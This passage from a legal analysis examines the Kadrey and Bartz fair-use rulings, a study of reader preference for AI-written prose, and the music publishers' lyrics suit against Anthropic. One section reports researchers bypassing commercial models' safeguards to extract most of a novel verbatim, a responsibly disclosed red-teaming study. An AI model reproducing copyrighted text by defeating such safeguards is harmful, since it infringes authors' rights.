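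On dilution, the authors had a few pages of an expert report, which mentioned articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales, at least in the short period afterwards. Chhabria said the authors had not shown whether Llama could write such books, whether the books competed with theirs, how many sales they would lose, or how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted work. He called the rest speculation, but acknowledged that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality".

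Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025), a law firm's note on the ruling, describes the dilution passage as dicta and the argument as novel. Alsup's rejection of the same kind of harm is more firmly part of his decision. He assumed there would be a flood of competing works, so to find for Anthropic on the fourth factor he had to hold that this harm doesn't count legally. Neither ruling binds other judges, though, so this difference matters less than which ruling a judge finds more convincing.

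A Ninth Circuit appeal could settle the question for the western states, but the one the *Kadrey* plaintiffs requested in June 2026 would not have. They asked to appeal only the ruling on downloading from pirate sites and reserved the right to raise dilution later, according to *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright suits. Meta opposed the request, and Chhabria denied it in July. In his order, quoted in the same blog's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), he called the downloading issue difficult and conceded that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point". But he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the Meta cases before him, and the Ninth Circuit could then take all the training issues together as "a tidy package".

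The first of the related trials, in a case brought by Entrepreneur Media, is now due to start on May 3, 2027, three weeks earlier than planned, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). Other plaintiffs suing Meta have sought the kind of evidence that the *Kadrey* authors lacked. They subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for material on topics including how well those companies' models generate literary work. A magistrate judge refused to order the companies to hand it over, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

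### Do readers prefer the machine?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers asked three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers with graduate training in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which came from a machine.

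When the researchers simply prompted the systems, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers, while lay readers gave mixed results. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means training an existing model further on selected texts, using the complete works of one author at a time. The experts' preference reversed. The results take the form of odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours the AI passage:

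| Experts' judgment | Prompted systems | ChatGPT fine-tuned on one author |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. The researchers estimated that this was 99.7% less than a professional writer would typically earn, though they didn't count the human work of turning raw output into a publishable book.

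The experiment is relevant to Chhabria's premise that AI writing can substitute for human writing without copying it. It doesn't affect Alsup's ruling on the fourth factor, because he had assumed that competing works would appear and held that they didn't count. The experiment also didn't measure sales. Readers chose between short passages, and someone who prefers a model's 450-word passage may still want a whole novel by an author they know.

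It also tested something different from the training in *Bartz*. A model fine-tuned on one novelist's complete works is not much like someone who absorbs all the classics and writes in a blend of them. The prompted systems are closer to that, and the experts disliked their prose. This is modest evidence that general training alone isn't enough for a model to replace accomplished literary writers, at least for expert readers and the models of 2025. Lay readers minded the prompted systems' writing less, and they buy most of the romance and spy novels that Chhabria was worried about.

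## The weight given to the absence of infringing outputs

Judge Chhabria worried about competing works that copy nothing from the books used to train a model. A model could also harm authors more directly, by giving users the text of their books. Judge Alsup, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the books almost word for word and could reproduce that text for users. He still ruled for the company, partly because the authors had never alleged that Claude had done so.

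Alsup quoted an internal Anthropic remark that the models memorized "A LOT, like A LOT", and in the next sentence called the purpose of training transformative "regardless".

Alsup explained that the copies went no further than the model. When Anthropic put a model into the public version of Claude, it added software that screened users' prompts and the model's replies. As a result, he wrote, the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books, or ever would.

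Alsup's wording grew firmer. He first wrote that the authors "do not allege" an infringing output. Four pages later he wrote "Our record shows the opposite", and said filtering software was there to "ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users". By the fourth factor, he wrote that the authors "concede" the point. The first statement concerns what the authors chose to plead, while the second concerns how well the software worked. To support his description of the filters, he cited three paragraphs from the authors' own expert but mentioned no test of the filters.

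### The comparison with Google Books

Alsup compared the filters to the limits in Google Books. Google had borrowed books from libraries, scanned them whole and let the public search them, showing only short snippets of text around the search term. The Second Circuit held in 2015 that this was fair use. Alsup wrote that the limits on how many snippets one user could see kept Google's search tool "from devolving into a reading tool". Bloomberg Law's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025) reports that he had already raised Anthropic's guardrails at a hearing in May and asked both sides for further briefing on the Google decision.

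Google and Anthropic both held whole books and controlled how much of them came out. But the Second Circuit knew how well Google's limits worked, while Alsup had no comparable evidence for Claude. In the Google case, researchers paid by the plaintiffs ran searches for weeks and never got as much as 16% of any book, and what they did get was mostly in scattered pieces.

The comparison with Google's snippets also helps Alsup more on the third fair use factor, the amount copied, than on the first, the purpose of the use. Snippets were part of what made Google's use transformative, because they helped searchers judge whether a book was relevant. Training would have the same purpose without Claude's filters. Alsup cited the same page of the Google decision under both factors, but that page comes from the Second Circuit's discussion of the third.

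### A reason for the ruling or a limit on it?

In his analysis of the first fair use factor, Alsup noted the absence of infringing outputs before he turned to the authors' arguments. He raised it again when answering their argument about memorized creative elements, which he said the models had not reproduced "to the public".

The absence of infringing outputs carries more weight under the third factor. Following the Google decision, Alsup treated the amount of a book that the public can see as more important than the amount copied. Since nobody had connected Claude's outputs to the authors' books, he found that copying the books whole was "especially reasonable".

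Under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market effect, the absence of infringing outputs rules out the simplest kind of harm, in which a reader gets the book from Claude instead of buying it. Alsup wrote that if Claude had supplied copies or infringing knockoffs, "this would be a different case", and that the authors were free to bring that case later.

Alsup doesn't explain how the case would differ if Claude's outputs had infringed. An author might have a separate claim over the outputs while the ruling on training still stood, or the training itself might no longer be fair use.

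Anthropic treats the ruling on training as independent of outputs. In a Fortune (2026) article about music companies that are suing Anthropic, the company cites *Bartz* in calling training "a transformative fair use". The law firm Reed Smith thought Alsup's remarks at the May hearing suggested that courts would treat the acquisition of training data separately from outputs.

Music publishers suing Anthropic take the opposite view, that a model's outputs show the purpose of its training. Some academic work supports linking outputs to purpose. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) quote an earlier paper's observation that when a model memorizes a work and generates it verbatim, "there is no transformation in content".

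Anthropic's reading fits Alsup's analysis of the first factor better. He called training transformative even though he assumed memorization, and he followed the rule from *Warhol* that a court must judge each use separately. Showing a user three chapters of a novel is a different use from training on it, so under that rule a court should judge the two separately, as Alsup did with training and piracy.

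This doesn't work as well for the other factors, where the absence of infringing outputs is among his reasons for favouring Anthropic. If Claude had produced such outputs, he would still have his argument from scale under the third factor. Under the fourth, a court would have to ask how many readers could use Claude in place of the book. On Alsup's reasoning, the training holding would probably survive if Claude occasionally reproduced protected text, but it would be much more vulnerable if Claude reproduced novels for anyone who asked.

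### One model released in three ways

Suppose a company trains a model on Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, and the model memorizes the whole book.

If the company releases the model behind a filter that always works, the facts match those Alsup assumed, and the training is fair use under his ruling. He extended that ruling to copies stored inside the model "if" training reasonably required them. He never explained why learning to write would require storing a book almost word for word, and memorization may be only a side effect of training. But in a footnote, he treated the stored copies as fair use without repeating the condition.

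If the filter fails and a user receives three chapters, Johnson has the "different case", but Alsup gave no guidance on how to decide it. He left open how much text would be too much, whether it matters that the user set out to defeat the filter, and whether the company or the user makes the infringing copy. He also didn't consider whether training that was fair when it took place could become infringing because of a leak two years later.

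The company might instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, letting anyone download the model and run it without a filter. Alsup had written of the stored copies that "that was as far as the training copies propagated towards the outside world", which would no longer be true. The Copyright Act gives authors a separate right to control distribution, and Alsup excused the scanned library copies partly because none of them left the company. By that reasoning, publishing weights that contain *The Feather Thief* looks a lot like distributing the book. The company could answer that people download a model to use it, not to extract a book. The order doesn't address this situation. Chhabria's ruling on Meta's Llama doesn't settle it either, because the experts in that case could extract only tiny fragments of the authors' books.

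Alsup's approach implies that a copy inside the model could infringe by itself, even if nobody ever saw it, since a copy needs a fair use defence only if it would otherwise infringe. But he only assumed that such copies existed. The authors had limited their suit to the right of reproduction and made no claim about adaptations of their books, and he declined to say whether that concession affected the copies stored in the models.

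In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, a German court ruled more directly that both text memorized in a model and the model's output can be infringing copies. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. It applies European law and has no force in the United States.

### Books extracted from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues, who work at Stanford and Yale, tested how much text they could get out of four commercial models. They ran their experiments from mid-August to mid-September 2025, about two months after Alsup's order. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from one run with each model:

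| Model | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok supplied the text without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had bypassed theirs. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

The researchers tried eleven in-copyright books, and most attempts produced 10% of the text or less. They extracted nearly all of four books from Claude, two in copyright and two in the public domain. They notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, when the method still worked on some of the systems.

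Alsup's assumption about memorization was therefore realistic for at least a few books. The results also cast doubt on his confidence in the filters, because Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, before he wrote that no infringing output ever reached users. Weeks of searching Google Books had produced less than 16% of a book in scattered pieces, while Claude produced almost an entire novel, although the people searching Google Books hadn't had to bypass any safeguards.

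The study is much weaker evidence about the plaintiffs. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorized by another model, and few books are quoted online as much as *Harry Potter*, so the results don't show that Claude could recite *The Feather Thief*. They also don't show that ordinary customers received whole books. Someone who has to defeat safeguards to read a novel is probably not a lost sale, though this argument is weaker for Gemini and Grok.

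Alsup had none of this evidence before him, and the authors had not made the allegation it might have supported. The settlement left class members free to sue over outputs, so they could still use such evidence.

### The song lyrics case

A case about infringing outputs was already under way in Alsup's district. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs, and the case is now before Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers ask her to rule that Anthropic infringed their copyrights both by training Claude on the lyrics and by reproducing them, and that neither was fair use.

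The publishers' investigators asked Claude for the lyrics and, according to the motion, got exact or nearly exact copies for all 499 songs. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports that the publishers cite Anthropic's own records of other users who wanted a translation, chords or help with homework and received lyrics without asking for them. The publishers also point to training examples in which human reviewers chose replies with accurate lyrics over replies with inaccurate ones. If Lee accepts that evidence, it would be hard to treat the outputs as an accident unrelated to the purpose of training.

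In January 2025 the court approved an agreement that required Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics, Music Business Worldwide reports. The publishers say that Claude has continued to reproduce some lyrics since they sued, including those of "White Christmas". Their account is much closer to a case in which the filter fails than to the record Alsup described, in which no infringing outputs reached users.

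Anthropic says that it trained on the lyrics along with billions of other works and cites *Bartz* to argue that this was transformative. It also argues that the person who prompts Claude is the infringer and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in question, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers reply that copying for a copyright owner's investigator still infringes. They also argue that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The guardrails could therefore count against Anthropic before Lee, even though similar software helped it before Alsup.

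Alsup also argued that when a company needs so many works, using one is about as reasonable as using the next. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, declared that the company had "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically and that similar works were "fungible". The publishers say this defeats the fair use defence, because under *Warhol* a company that doesn't need a particular work lacks a justification for copying it.

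In March 2025 Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics, but she did not decide whether the training was fair use (Brittain, 2025). In October 2025 she let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement. Anthropic says the publishers dropped those claims in April 2026, the night before it filed its own motion. Without those claims, the publishers can hold Anthropic liable for infringing outputs only by showing that it infringed directly, so the dispute over who produces an output matters more.

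Judge Lee heard argument on fair use on October 21, 2026. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics showed a threat to demand for the publishers' songs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, answered that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other language model. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee thought "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case.

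She was less patient with Anthropic at another hearing on October 30. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

A word-for-word copy of "White Christmas" belongs to Alsup's "different case". A new song that copies no protected expression falls under his comparison with schoolchildren, so it wouldn't count as market harm. A mash-up could fall into either category, depending on how much of the original lyrics it keeps. If Lee judges outputs separately from training, Anthropic could win on training and still owe damages for the lyrics Claude reproduced. If she agrees with the publishers that the outputs are the purpose of the training, *Bartz* will help Anthropic much less.

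She had not ruled on fair use by early December 2026. On November 4 a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' claims in a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.
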